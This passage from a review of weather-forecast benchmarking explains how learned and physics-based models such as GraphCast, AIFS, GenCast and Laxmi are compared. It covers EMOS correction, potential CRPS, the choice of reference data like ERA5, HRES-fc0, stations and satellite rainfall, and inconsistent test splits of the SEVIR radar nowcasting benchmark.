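The review covers articles up to April 2023 and excludes weather and climate, so its 79% failure rate does not carry over to learned weather models. Weather researchers also have a strong standard baseline with public archived forecasts, HRES, which the reviewed field lacked. The first of the two conditions is still a problem in weather forecasting, particularly in claims about speed and energy.

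### Post-processing with EMOS

Wessel and colleagues made their correction with ensemble model output statistics, or EMOS, a common method of post-processing. Raw ensembles often have a bias, such as winds that are consistently too strong at one station, and too little spread. EMOS corrects both by learning from recent errors. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, used it for wind speed as follows:

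1. Take the forecasts for one station and one lead time from the past 60 days, together with the wind that the station measured.
2. Reduce each day's 50 ensemble members to their mean $\bar f$ and variance $S^2$.
3. Choose a family of distributions for the corrected forecast. For wind, Kocsis and Baran chose a normal distribution cut off at zero, because wind speed cannot be negative.
4. Link its location $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$ to the ensemble:

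$$\mu=a+b^2\bar f,\qquad \sigma^2=c^2+d^2S^2.$$

5. Find the values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that give the lowest mean CRPS over the 60 days.
6. Insert the mean and variance of the new ensemble to get the corrected forecast. The next day, move the 60-day window forward and fit again.

The numbers $a$ and $b$ correct the bias, $c$ adds uncertainty that the ensemble always leaves out, and $d$ rescales its spread. The squares keep the variance from going negative and ensure that a windier ensemble never produces a calmer corrected forecast.

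If the fit gives $a=0.5$, $b^2=0.8$, $c^2=1$ and $d^2=1.5$, and today's ensemble has a mean of 6 m/s and a variance of 1, the corrected location is 0.5 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.3 m/s and the corrected variance is 1 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.5. A roughly normal raw ensemble would give a 2% chance of wind above 8 m/s. The corrected forecast gives about 4%, despite its lower centre, because the raw ensemble's spread was too narrow.

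Kocsis and Baran applied the method to both ECMWF ensembles, the physics-based IFS and the learned AIFS-CRPS, which became operational in July 2025. They collected forecasts for 9,246 weather stations from 1 July to 30 November 2025. They needed the early forecasts for fitting, so the test ran from 13 September to 30 November.

The raw learned ensemble did worse than the raw IFS ensemble at every lead time from one to fifteen days, with a CRPS about 4% higher. After EMOS correction, the IFS ensemble was significantly better only for the first four days and on day 15. The learned ensemble was slightly better from day 5 to day 12, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second correction method, quantile regression, gave similar results, with a somewhat larger advantage for the IFS.

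Both raw ensembles also did worse than climatology, which here meant the latest 50 wind measurements from the same station. Climatology had an advantage because those measurements already reflect the hills, trees and buildings around the station, whereas the raw forecast describes the nearest point on a model grid. After correction, both ensembles beat climatology significantly up to day 11, so their raw forecasts contained information about the coming weather.

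For a weather service that corrects its wind forecasts anyway, the choice between the two ensembles therefore mattered much less than it appeared from the raw scores. The result covers only one variable and less than three months. ECMWF's developers had found the learned ensemble ahead for raw wind forecasts in the tropics and northern extratropics in 2024, using a different period and set of stations. ECMWF has since upgraded both systems, in May 2026.

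The quality of the correction also matters. Wessel and colleagues fitted theirs to IFS forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to forecasts from 2022, after ECMWF had updated the IFS. They also used a faster fitting method than usual. A correction fitted more carefully and to newer forecasts might have reduced the learned models' lead further. Correcting the learned models too might have widened that lead, although their developers had already tuned them to ECMWF's analyses, which served as the truth in the main test.

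### Comparing an average with a single run

A strong baseline can still be unsuitable if it produces a different type of forecast from the model being tested. A network trained on squared error outputs the conditional mean, whereas HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing the two directly mixes up differences in forecast type with differences in quality.

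In the earlier example of a storm with two possible wind speeds, always forecasting the average gave an RMSE 29% lower than picking one of the speeds at random, although neither forecast contained more information than the other. The reduction is the same for any distribution of outcomes, because a random draw from that distribution has twice the mean squared error of the conditional mean.

HRES starts from the best available estimate of the atmosphere, so it is not quite a random pick from the possible outcomes. Averaging lowers RMSE only slightly at short lead times, when those outcomes are close together, but at a week or more a learned model could beat HRES on RMSE by a wide margin through averaging alone. A conditional mean rarely reaches the strongest winds or highest temperatures, though, so a model that predicts one can do worse than HRES in a test that counts only those extremes.

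One remedy is to compare ensembles with ensembles. Many models produce only a single forecast, however, and for these Gneiting and colleagues proposed the potential CRPS. They convert every model's forecasts into probabilities by the same method, isotonic distributional regression, and then score the probabilities:

1. For one model, place and lead time, pair each forecast in the test period with its outcome.
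2. Find the set of probability distributions with the lowest possible mean CRPS, on the condition that a higher forecast never leads to a distribution shifted towards lower values.
3. Report that mean CRPS as the model's score.

Suppose a model forecasts 10, 12, 14 and 16 °C on four days and the outcomes are 11, 15, 13 and 17 °C. The forecast rises from the second day to the third but the outcome falls, so the method pools those two days and gives each an equal chance of 13 and 15 °C. It assigns 11 °C to the first day and 17 °C to the last with certainty, so both have a CRPS of zero. On each pooled day, the forecast probability is off by 0.5 over a range of two degrees, which gives a CRPS of 0.5² × 2 = 0.5 °C. The potential CRPS is the average over the four days, 0.25 °C.

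The potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes and several forecasts based on the same information. A forecast of the conditional mean had an RMSE of 7.58, while a forecast of the value with a 10% chance of being exceeded had an RMSE of 12.46. Both had a potential CRPS of 3.52. The drawback is that a forecast always five degrees too warm scores as well as it would without the bias, because the score measures how well a forecast could perform after a user corrects it.

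The main objection to the method is that it fits the correction to the same cases that it scores. In the four-day example, the correction turned a forecast of 10 °C into exactly 11 °C, which no forecaster could have known to do before seeing the outcome. With the roughly 730 forecasts for each place in WeatherBench 2, the problem is smaller but remains. Gneiting and colleagues accept that this makes the score slightly optimistic. They also found that HRES's potential CRPS was close to the actual CRPS of the IFS ensemble, which suggests that the bias is modest for ordinary weather.

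Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, using a version of the score for extremes. They fitted the correction to data from 2018 and 2019 and scored HRES and Pangu-Weather on 2020. Each model's score worsened by more than the difference between the two models, and the scores for extreme pressure one day ahead became about six times as high. But both models' scores worsened by similar amounts, and their order mostly stayed the same. The potential CRPS is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy a user would get for extremes, although it may still rank models correctly.

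Gneiting and colleagues found that a GraphCast version started from ECMWF's live analysis beat HRES on the 2020 forecasts of pressure, temperature and wind at all five lead times they tested. This looks like the fairest available comparison, since both models started from the same data and were scored against the same truth. But Biegert and colleagues note that GraphCast's developers tuned this version on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

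The original GraphCast avoids that leak because its training data end in 2019. It beat HRES for pressure and wind whether forecasts were scored against ERA5 or ECMWF's live analysis, but for temperature the result depended on which was used, so its advantage there is less convincing. However, its forecasts started from ERA5, which gave them the benefit of later observations, so neither version of GraphCast gives a completely fair test.

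### Equal grids, starting data and deadlines

A comparison can still favour one model if the models differ in resolution. In the wind study, the IFS ensemble had a grid spacing of about 9 km and the learned ensemble about 30 km. Kocsis and Baran think this may partly explain the raw IFS ensemble's lead, since a finer grid represents hills and coasts better. Comparing both on a common coarse grid, like the one in WeatherBench 2, would remove that advantage, but whether this is fair depends on how the forecasts will be used. Someone who needs the wind at one station should compare them at full resolution, because that is how they would receive them.

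Differences in resolution also distort claims about energy use. Kocsis and Baran say that the learned ensemble uses about a thousand times less energy than the physics-based one, but the two run at different resolutions. Halving a physics-based model's grid spacing gives it four times as many cells and roughly halves its time step, so it needs about eight times as much computation. If energy use scales the same way, running the IFS at 30 km instead of 9 km would cut its energy use by a factor of about 37. The learned model would still use perhaps 27 times less energy, but a comparison at equal accuracy, as McGreivy and Hakim recommend, would also need the coarser IFS's scores.

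Starting data can also differ between a test and real use. ERA5 arrives several days late, so a model that starts from it in an archive test needs another source in practice, and that source may not match the model's inputs exactly. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) started its live NeuralGCM forecasts from a US analysis that had 33 of the 37 vertical levels the model required and lacked two cloud variables, so it had to fill the gaps by interpolation and estimation.

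Deadlines matter most for the human baseline. Because HRES output is delayed, forecasters who issue a bulletin at 03 UTC have to rely on the 18 UTC run. A test that compares their bulletin with a learned model's 00 UTC forecast gives the model six more hours of observations. The comparison is fair only if the learned forecast was ready by 03 UTC.

### A baseline for deciding when to plant

For some users, the best baseline is what they would do without a forecast. Indian farmers who depend on rain need to know when the monsoon will arrive in their area. If they plant during an early burst of rain and a dry spell follows, the crop can fail. Masiwal and colleagues used the historical average onset date in each area as their baseline because farmers often know it already.

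The test covered six learned or hybrid models and the IFS. Onset of the rains was the start of the first five-day wet spell with at least the typical rainfall for the place, with a calendar rule to exclude false starts. Forecasts started twice a week from May each year, regardless of when the rains came. Some tests start their forecasts a few days before a known event, which makes it hard to see how often a model would raise a false alarm in an ordinary week.

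For 2019 to 2024, most models beat the average onset date at lead times of up to 15 days. In India's core monsoon zone, their typical error was about two days smaller. At 16 to 30 days, most matched the average date or did worse. The sample was too small for a firm ranking because it had only one onset per year in each of roughly ten grid cells.

To get more cases, Masiwal and colleagues added forecasts for 1965 to 1978, before the learned models' training data begin. The models then appeared more skilful, mainly because the baseline, the average onset date, did worse. Onset dates were more unusual in the earlier years, and the baseline's error was about a day larger over the combined period. If a model's error stays at six days while the baseline's rises from eight to nine, the model's skill score rises from 25% to 33% even though its forecasts are no better. Skill scores from different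 periods are therefore comparable only if the baseline's error is reported with them.

The results helped India's agriculture ministry choose models for the forecasts it sent to 38 million farmers in 2025. The ministry used NeuralGCM and ECMWF's single-forecast AIFS, blended with historical rainfall statistics. GenCast had scored well but was too slow to test over many years, and FuXi sometimes forecast no monsoon onset during a summer.

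That year, the monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled for more than two weeks. Both chosen models had forecast the pause in runs that started on 20 May, whereas the average date would have given farmers no warning. The physics-based IFS also beat the average date in the earlier tests. The benchmark therefore supports using these learned models where farmers would otherwise have no local forecast, but it does not show that they are better than the IFS.

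## Which data should count as the truth?

No dataset records the true weather everywhere, so every test uses an imperfect reference. The choice of reference matters because learned models reproduce errors in their training data. If a dataset is a degree too warm over a mountain range, a model trained on it will tend to have the same bias, and testing the model against that dataset won't reveal the error.

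### What each reference measures

ERA5 and ECMWF's live analysis both rely on the IFS. ERA5 uses a fixed version from 2016 and is consistent over the decades, which makes it suitable for calculating what is normal or extreme at each place. For the live analysis, researchers usually use HRES-fc0, the state of an HRES forecast at hour zero. In 2022, HRES-fc0 came from a newer IFS version with 9 km cells and more observations. But ECMWF keeps updating the IFS, so HRES-fc0 has no long, consistent history.

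According to Rasp and colleagues, ERA5 is good for pressure, and for wind and temperature well above the ground. It is less reliable near the surface, where observations are sparse and small-scale processes matter more. ECMWF's *Low frequency variability and trends* lists several local faults in ERA5's surface temperatures, including errors over the Great Lakes and difficulty with Australian stations that report at non-standard times.

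Weather stations measure temperature and wind directly, but only at one point, and a station in a valley may not represent the average over its grid cell. Their coverage is uneven and their quality varies. They also aren't fully independent of the analyses, because ECMWF uses observations from many of them to produce both ERA5 and HRES-fc0.

Rain gauges have the same coverage problem and tend to read low because wind and splashing keep some of the rain out. Radar fills in the area between gauges by converting echoes from raindrops into rain rates. Maps that combine the two are considered closest to the truth, according to Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026) in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*. But these maps miss much of the tropics and can contain artificial jumps. The US Stage IV map, for example, joins estimates from 12 regional centres, and differences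 in their methods can cause such jumps, according to NCICS, a climate research institute in North Carolina. Satellites cover the tropics and the oceans, but algorithms must infer rain from their microwave and infrared measurements.

| Reference | Main weaknesses | Models likely to share its errors |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | Old IFS version, coarse grid, poor rainfall | Original GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi, GenCast and others trained only on ERA5 |
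| HRES-fc0 | Changes with each IFS update, no long history | HRES, the IFS ensemble, and models fine-tuned on it, such as WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen |
| Weather stations | Uneven coverage, one point per station | Models trained on station data, such as WeatherNext 3 |
| Rain gauges | Low readings in wind, large gaps | Models trained or corrected with gauge data |
| Radar | Errors in converting echoes to rain, little tropical coverage | Nowcasting models trained on radar |
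| Satellite rainfall | Indirect estimates, unreliable over frozen ground | Models trained on satellite rainfall |

Learned models can also reproduce effects of how the reference data were made. ERA5 combines observations in 12-hour blocks, from 21 to 09 UTC and from 09 to 21 UTC. A forecast from 00 to 06 UTC stays inside one block, so a model trained on ERA5 only has to imitate the old IFS version used to produce it. By 12 UTC the forecast is in the next block, and the model must also predict how new observations will have shifted the analysis. As a result, the errors of these models relative to HRES zigzag every six hours. Rasp and colleagues attribute the pattern to training and testing on ERA5, and expect it to reverse for forecasts that start at 06 or 18 UTC.

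### The same forecasts against two references

Van Velthoven and colleagues scored their four learned ensembles and the IFS ensemble once against ERA5 and once against HRES-fc0. The table gives the results for 48-hour forecasts of temperature over land in 2022. Each column compares the learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble scored against the same reference.

| Model | Training data | Starting data | CRPS against ERA5 | CRPS against HRES-fc0 |
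|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchesWeatherGen | ERA5 | ERA5 | Lower than IFS | 58.4% higher |
| U-Cast | ERA5 | ERA5 | Lower than IFS | 43.2% higher |
| GenCast-mini | ERA5 | ERA5 | Lower than IFS | 60.7% higher |
| WeatherNext 2 | ERA5, then HRES-fc0 | HRES-fc0 | Lower than IFS | 30.6% lower |

Four learned models beat the physics-based ensemble when their forecasts were scored against ERA5, but three of them lost badly when the same forecasts were scored against HRES-fc0. A test against either dataset alone would have shown only one of these results.

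A constant difference between the references can be enough to cause such a reversal. Suppose two models each have random errors of 1 °C around their own reference, and one reference is 1.2 °C warmer than the other. Each model has an RMSE of 1 °C against its own reference and √(1² + 1.2²), or 1.56 °C, against the other. Each model therefore looks 56% worse than the other when both are scored against the other's reference, although they forecast equally well.

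The differences between HRES-fc0 and ERA5 are large enough to matter. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues found lower temperatures in HRES-fc0 than in ERA5 across most of the tropics and in southern and eastern Asia, but higher ones in some Arctic and northern mid-latitude areas. The two also differ over mountains, because HRES-fc0's 9 km grid captures peaks and valleys that ERA5 smooths out. Van Velthoven and colleagues averaged everything onto a 1.5° grid, which removes much of that detail, so the large-scale differences probably mattered more in their test.

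The reversal therefore probably comes from the data that each model was trained on and started from. Three models with quite different designs all fell behind the IFS ensemble when HRES-fc0 was used as the truth, and only WeatherNext 2, which was fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, stayed ahead. But this comparison doesn't establish the cause, because WeatherNext 2 also has a different design and more recent training data. Its developers also changed both its training data and its starting data, so the effects of the two can't be separated. A clean test would fine-tune copies of one model on each reference, then run each copy from both references.

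Wessel and colleagues came closer to such a test with two versions of GenCast. The original, trained on and started from ERA5, clearly beat the IFS ensemble when scored against ERA5 in 2020 but was the worst model when scored against HRES-fc0. WeatherGen, the operational version, started from the live analysis and beat the IFS ensemble when scored against HRES-fc0 in 2022. The two versions have largely the same design, so the training and starting data are a more convincing explanation for the difference, though the versions were tested on different years.

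### Each model's own analysis, or one reference for all

One convention is to score each model against the analysis it was trained on or starts from. WeatherBench 2 follows this for everything except rain. The argument for it is that a model shouldn't be penalized for differences between two analyses of the current weather. Rasp and colleagues found that scoring HRES against ERA5 worsens its scores most in the first days, and that some of the penalty for temperature near the ground remains even at long lead times.

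The drawback is that the models then have different targets, and one may be easier to match. ERA5 contains less fine detail than the HRES analysis, so a model scored against ERA5 has less detail to predict. The convention also hides errors that a forecast shares with its own analysis. If an analysis is 2 °C too warm in a valley without stations, a forecast with the same error gets a perfect score there.

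The alternative is to score every model against the same reference, but this favours the models that were trained on it. In the 2020 forecasts rescored by Van Velthoven and colleagues, the choice of reference changed which model was ahead. GraphCast and HRES had nearly equal two-day temperature errors over land when each was scored against its own analysis (0.98 and 0.96 °C). When both were scored against one model's reference, that model was clearly ahead.

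A common reference matters even more in tests of extremes, because the reference also determines which events count. Wessel and colleagues looked for cases in 2022 where the temperature at a grid point exceeded its 1979–2017 record in ERA5. ERA5 had 622,799 such cases and HRES-fc0 had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Many of the others fell on similar days at nearby points. Scoring each model against its own reference would have tested the models on largely different sets of records.

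Wessel and colleagues also showed how the disagreement changes a score. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen gave much higher probabilities than the IFS ensemble did to the records that appeared only in HRES-fc0. These forecasts counted as hits when scored against HRES-fc0 but as false alarms when scored against ERA5. The learned models clearly led against HRES-fc0, but the results against ERA5 were mixed, with the IFS ensemble getting the better Brier score for records at 00 UTC.

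Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 the more reliable of the two datasets because it has a finer grid and uses a newer model and additional observations. That is a reasonable choice for models that start from the live analysis. The researchers also tried a corrected Brier score that treats disagreement between the datasets as random misclassification. With this correction, the learned models beat the IFS ensemble whichever dataset served as the truth. However, the disagreement is partly systematic and clusters over mountains and coasts, so treating it as random is a considerable simplification.

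The best practice with gridded data is to compare all models against one reference and then repeat the test with another, as Van Velthoven and colleagues did. A ranking that holds with both references is more credible, but ERA5 and HRES-fc0 both depend on the IFS and could share an error. If the ranking reverses, neither result shows which model is closer to the actual weather.

### Stations as a third opinion

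Direct observations can help break such a tie. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts with observations from 5,778 weather stations, using the nearest land grid point for each station and defining extremes from its own history. For record heat, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than the IFS ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, while WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. Both models also had smaller but statistically significant leads for less extreme heat. This supports the result against HRES-fc0, although both models' advantages at 72 hours were much smaller than the 24% that WeatherNext 2 had shown for records in that comparison.

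Learned models also look less accurate when tested against weather stations than against ERA5. In *MAUSAM*, Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025) tested seven learned models over India, including GraphCast, GenCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's AIFS. They compared temperature and wind forecasts for 2022 with ERA5 and with measurements from 458 stations. The average errors were 15% to 45% larger against the stations, and about twice as large for forecasts 15 days ahead.

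Most of the models had their smallest errors against ERA5, on which they had trained. Microsoft's Aurora, which had also trained on HRES forecasts and many other datasets, had its smallest errors against HRES data. A version of GraphCast fine-tuned on HRES data was closest to ERA5 for the first day and to HRES after that. These results again suggest that a model's errors look smallest against the kind of data it learned from.

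Gupta and colleagues conclude that tests against reanalysis can overstate skill. That seems right, but some of the extra error at stations comes from comparing a grid-cell average with a single point. Suppose a forecast of the grid-cell average is typically off by 1.5 °C, and the temperature at the station typically differs from that average by 1 °C. If the two errors are independent, the error at the station is √(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.8 °C, which is 20% larger even though the forecast is no worse. A mismatch of fixed size should matter less as forecast errors grow, though, so it can't easily explain why the gap was widest at 15 days.

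A common station reference is still useful for ranking models on the same grid, since they all face the same mismatch. In the Indian test, the best model depended on the variable. AIFS and Aurora were the most accurate for temperature, FourCastNet (an early NVIDIA model) and GraphCast for the east–west wind, and AIFS for the north–south wind.

### Why ERA5 is a poor reference for rain

Choosing a reference is hardest for precipitation. Rasp and colleagues say that rain measurements, such as those from radar, are not directly assimilated into ERA5, and Gupta and colleagues note that it uses no rainfall data from India. Lavers (2023) explains in *An improved estimate of daily precipitation from the ERA5 reanalysis* that ERA5's rainfall is instead the total from short physics-based forecasts that start from the analysis. Scoring rain forecasts against ERA5 therefore means comparing them with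 another forecast, although a very short one.

That forecast depends on a simplified formula for convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces showers and thunderstorms. The formula makes rain start too often, producing too many days of drizzle and too few of heavy rain. Schmitt and colleagues cite studies in which ERA5 had rain in the tropics about twice as often as satellite products did, and at the wrong time of day. It also had 25% to 34% too little rain from the large thunderstorm clusters that supply more than half of tropical rainfall.

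Lavers, Simmons and colleagues (2022), in *An evaluation of ERA5 precipitation for climate monitoring*, compared ERA5's daily totals with 5,637 stations over 2001 to 2020. The random errors were smallest in the extratropical winter, when broad weather fronts bring much of the rain, and largest in the tropics. They recommend using ERA5 rainfall mostly outside the tropics. A global rain score against ERA5 gives a lot of weight to the tropics, where ERA5 is least reliable.

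Such a test rewards a learned model for reproducing ERA5's drizzle and penalizes one with more realistic rain. WeatherBench 2's precipitation ranking relies on ERA5, so it partly measures how well each model imitates the old IFS.

### MAUSAM's test against Indian rain gauges

Gupta and colleagues tested GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS against a daily rainfall map that the Indian weather service makes from up to 6,995 gauges. The test covered the 2022 and 2024 monsoons, from late May to early October. All three models forecast the national total well one day ahead, though they predicted slightly too much rain throughout the season.

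The excess may come partly from the gauges, because gauges that read low make an accurate forecast look too wet. In the four regions studied, the models also had too much light rain, too little moderate and heavy rain, and too few days with more than 50 mm. Low gauge readings can't explain the shortage of moderate and heavy rain, since correcting them would make it larger. Some of the shortage could come from comparing a grid-cell average with a map based on few gauges, because rain at one point reaches higher extremes than the average over a cell.

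The models' rainfall distributions were close to ERA5's, and their forecasts agreed better with ERA5 than with the gauges, as one would expect if they had learned from ERA5 to spread rain over too many days. A test against ERA5 would have missed most of the shortage of heavy rain in their forecasts.

GraphCast had the smallest day-ahead errors in all four regions in 2024, but it underpredicted extreme rain the most. This fits its training on squared error, which favours smooth forecasts. AIFS came closest to the observed frequency of heavy rain. For forecasts several days ahead, AIFS had smaller errors than GraphCast in 2024, but GraphCast was usually better in 2022. Gupta and colleagues say that a firm ranking of the two would need more seasons.

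### What happened when a model trained on satellite rain

If ERA5's rainfall is the problem, developers can train on other rainfall data. Schmitt and colleagues did this with Laxmi, a version of the ensemble model AIFS-CRPS retrained on rainfall from IMERG, NASA's satellite-based record. They kept the network's design, the CRPS objective and ERA5 data for the rest of the atmosphere. Comparing Laxmi with AIFS-CRPS is therefore a much better controlled experiment than comparing unrelated models, although the team also changed parts of the training schedule.

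Laxmi's training data ran from June 2000 to December 2023. Its test covered 94 ensemble forecasts from 2024 and left out latitudes beyond 60°, where IMERG is unreliable over frozen ground. One day ahead, Laxmi's CRPS for daily rainfall was 19.3% lower than that of AIFS-CRPS and 20.1% lower than that of the IFS ensemble. Its lead over AIFS-CRPS shrank to 3.4% by day ten.

For rain above the 95th percentile, Laxmi's Brier skill score relative to climatology was 57.2% higher than AIFS-CRPS's one day ahead. A skill score of 0.31 compared with 0.20, for example, would be a difference of about that size. The Brier score itself was lower by a smaller percentage.

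Laxmi also forecast heavy rain more often. Falls of more than 50 mm a day were 68% as frequent in its forecasts as in IMERG, compared with about 30% for both AIFS-CRPS and the IFS. These percentages compare only frequency, so they don't measure whether the rain was forecast in the right place. Laxmi forecast no falls above 300 mm a day, while the IFS forecast them about a tenth as often as they were observed.

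Schmitt and colleagues also compared forecasts of where total rainfall would exceed a threshold during ten tropical storms that made landfall in India. At 150 mm, Laxmi had the best Brier score for seven storms, the IFS for two and AIFS-CRPS for one. At 250 mm, Laxmi and the IFS were each best for five. With only ten storms, these counts are weak evidence about which model forecasts extreme rain best.

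The main weakness of all these results is that IMERG was both Laxmi's training target and the truth the forecasts were scored against. This gave Laxmi the same advantage that ERA5-trained models have when tested against ERA5. AIFS-CRPS had learned to predict ERA5's rainfall, so part of its deficit comes from the difference between ERA5 and IMERG. One day ahead, its ensemble spread was only half its typical error, which makes it look overconfident. The mismatch between datasets may explain some of this, because a fixed difference adds to the error but not to the spread.

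There are good reasons to think Laxmi's rain is also more realistic. Schmitt and colleagues cite comparisons with radar and gauges in which IMERG performed best among global satellite products, and the gauge results from India show the same shortage of heavy rain that Laxmi partly corrects. But IMERG has its own errors, and Laxmi will have learned some of them.

Two more tests would help show whether Laxmi's forecasts are better or just closer to IMERG. The first would use post-processing to correct AIFS-CRPS and the IFS ensemble towards IMERG before comparing them with Laxmi. If most of the 19% difference disappeared, a weather service could get much the same benefit without retraining the network. The second would score all three models against independent measurements, such as Indian gauges or the radar and gauge maps available in the United States.

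## What do the standard precipitation benchmarks measure?

Researchers mostly test forecasts of rain in the next hour or two against radar images instead of ERA5, so radar supplies both the model's input and the observations used to score its forecasts. *SEVIR* (Veillette, Samsi and Mattioli, 2020) is one of the most widely used of these benchmarks.

### What SEVIR contains

SEVIR holds radar images of 20,393 weather events in the United States from 2017 to 2019. Each event covers a square 384 km wide for four hours, with an image every five minutes and pixels 1 km across. Most events also have satellite images or lightning data.

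SEVIR's radar images show vertically integrated liquid, an estimate of the water in the column of air above each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. High values usually mean heavy rain, but they are not rain rates at the ground. Veillette and colleagues picked some events at random times, favoring places with strong radar echoes, and others from official reports of floods, hail, tornadoes and similar weather. Heavy rain is therefore much more common in SEVIR than in ordinary weather.

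In the nowcasting task, a model receives 13 images and predicts the next 12, which cover one hour. Models are trained on data from before 1 June 2019 and tested on the rest. Veillette and colleagues cut each event into three overlapping sequences, which gave 44,760 sequences for training and 12,144 for testing. The test sequences therefore come from 4,048 events. None of these events occurred between January and May, so the test set excludes most of the spring tornado season.

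Six thresholds (16, 74, 133, 160, 181 and 219) turn each image into six yes-or-no maps. Comparing a forecast map with the observed one, pixel by pixel, gives the number of hits $H$, misses $M$, false alarms $F$ and correct rejections $C$. The critical success index is

$$\mathrm{CSI}=\frac{H}{H+M+F}.$$

The critical success index (CSI) ignores correct rejections, the pixels where no storm was forecast and none occurred, because there are usually so many of them. Suppose a storm covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel map, and a forecast has 60 hits, 40 misses and 30 false alarms. The forecast is right at 99.3% of pixels, but a forecast of no storm at all would be right at 99%. The CSI separates the two clearly, with 60/(60 + 40 + 30) ≈ 0.46 for the first forecast and 0 for the second.

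The Heidke skill score, or HSS, keeps the correct rejections but removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\mathrm{HSS}=\frac{2(HC-MF)}{(H+M)(M+C)+(H+F)(F+C)}.$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of no storm scores 0. The forecast in the example scores 0.63.

### Optical flow against the first networks

The submitted version of the SEVIR paper compared its networks only with persistence, which repeats the last radar image. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, asked for a comparison with optical flow, which moves the last image along its recent path (NeurIPS, *SEVIR*, 2020). The same reviewer asked for a validation set so that later researchers would not overfit to the test storms. According to the conference's summary of the reviews, the researchers then added optical flow.

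Veillette and colleagues trained one network design with several objectives. The networks trained on squared error, with or without an added measure of texture, had lower squared errors than both baselines. Their CSI was higher than that of persistence but no better than that of the new baseline, optical flow. The reviewer was surprised by how well optical flow did and thought the result strengthened the paper.

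An adversarial objective, which penalises images that a second network can tell apart from real ones, worked better. At the threshold of 74, the network trained this way had the highest CSI for forecasts from about 25 minutes ahead. At 133, its CSI was slightly below that of optical flow.

Veillette and colleagues also measured how closely the texture of each forecast resembled real radar images. Persistence and optical flow did well on this measure because they largely copy a real image, so a forecast can look realistic and still put the rain in the wrong place.

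The published paper did not define a standard validation set for nowcasting, so later groups had to choose their own.

### One name, several tests

By late 2026, researchers were reporting SEVIR scores from several tests. *AlignPre* (Yu, Lin and Li, 2026) used two of them. *ForeSay* (Ling, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues, 2026) used a third. The mean CSI in the table is an average over the six thresholds and all lead times.

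| Test | Grid width | Images in and out | Test data from | Test sequences | Best mean CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SEVIR | 384 pixels | 13 and 12 | June 2019 | 12,144 | Not reported |
| Yu and colleagues, 60 minutes | 384 pixels | 13 and 12 | Probably June 2019 | 12,159 | 0.4605 |
| Ling and colleagues, 100 minutes | 128 pixels | 5 and 20 | Probably June 2019 | 8,096 | 0.3706 |
| Yu and colleagues, 100 minutes | 128 pixels | 5 and 20 | October 2019 | 7,220 | 0.3169 |

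The original test has 12,144 sequences and the one used by Ling and colleagues has 8,096. These are three and two times 4,048, so both tests probably contain the same 4,048 events, each cut into three sequences in the original and two in the other. Yu and colleagues started a new sequence every five images for their 100-minute test, which gives five sequences per event. Their 7,220 sequences therefore come from only 1,444 events, all from the last three months of the year.

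A model's score depends heavily on the test. Nagashima and colleagues used the same 8,096 sequences as Ling and colleagues and reported a mean CSI of 0.3259 for AlphaPre, a network from 2025. When Yu and colleagues ran AlphaPre's published weights on their own 100-minute test, it scored 0.2765. That drop of 0.049 is nearly three times their own model's lead over its closest rival in the same test (0.017). Someone comparing scores across the two papers could easily conclude that one model was better when it had only been tested on different storms.

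The ranking of models can also change from one test to another. NowcastNet, a network that combines a motion forecast with generated detail, ranked second from last among the ten baselines in Nagashima and colleagues' table but third out of thirteen in Yu and colleagues' 100-minute test. Its developers had not released the training code, so Yu and colleagues rebuilt the model from its published description. The two tests may therefore have used noticeably different versions of the model, as well as different storms.

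On the 60-minute test, which is closest to the original, the mean CSI has risen slowly, from 0.429 for Earthformer, a network from 2022, to 0.4605 for Yu and colleagues' model. The CSI for the heaviest rain, at the threshold of 219, has risen more, from 0.134 to 0.204. Even so, only about a fifth of the pixels where the new model forecast such rain or the radar observed it had both.

Part of Yu and colleagues' lead comes from training on the score. After ordinary training, their model had a mean CSI of 0.413, below Earthformer and several others. They then adjusted it with a smoothed version of the hit, miss and false-alarm counts and used a sampling method that gives the past images more influence. Together these changes raised the mean CSI to 0.4605 but worsened the CRPS of a four-member ensemble by 9%. Another model, FlowCast, had the best CRPS.

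### Grids, ensembles and missing baselines

Scores on the same benchmark also depend on the resolution at which they are computed. The model built by Ling and colleagues produces images 256 pixels wide, but earlier papers reported scores at 128 pixels. Ling and colleagues scored their forecasts at both sizes and concluded that the values are "not interchangeable". On MeteoNet, a French radar benchmark, averaging the images down to 128 pixels raised the model's mean CSI from 0.415 to 0.447. The best rival scored 0.439 at 128 pixels, so the new model wins at equal resolution but would appear to lose if its 256-pixel score were used.

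A coarser grid usually improves scores because a storm that is two pixels out of place on the fine grid is only one pixel out on the coarse one. But averaging also lowers isolated peaks and can push them below a threshold. On CIKM, another radar benchmark, the mean CSI fell slightly at the smaller size.

Some comparisons also set a combination of many forecasts against a single one. Nagashima and colleagues run their model 16 times and merge the results with a probability-matched mean, which takes the location of the rain from the average forecast and the range of intensities from the individual ones. The merged forecast has a mean CSI of 0.361 on SEVIR, compared with 0.326 for AlphaPre, which produces one forecast. A single run of the new model scores 0.339, so more than half of its lead comes from merging. The gain from merging is a legitimate advantage if a weather service can run the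 model 16 times, but it is weaker evidence of the network's quality. Nagashima and colleagues report that their model also beat another generative model with an ensemble of the same size.

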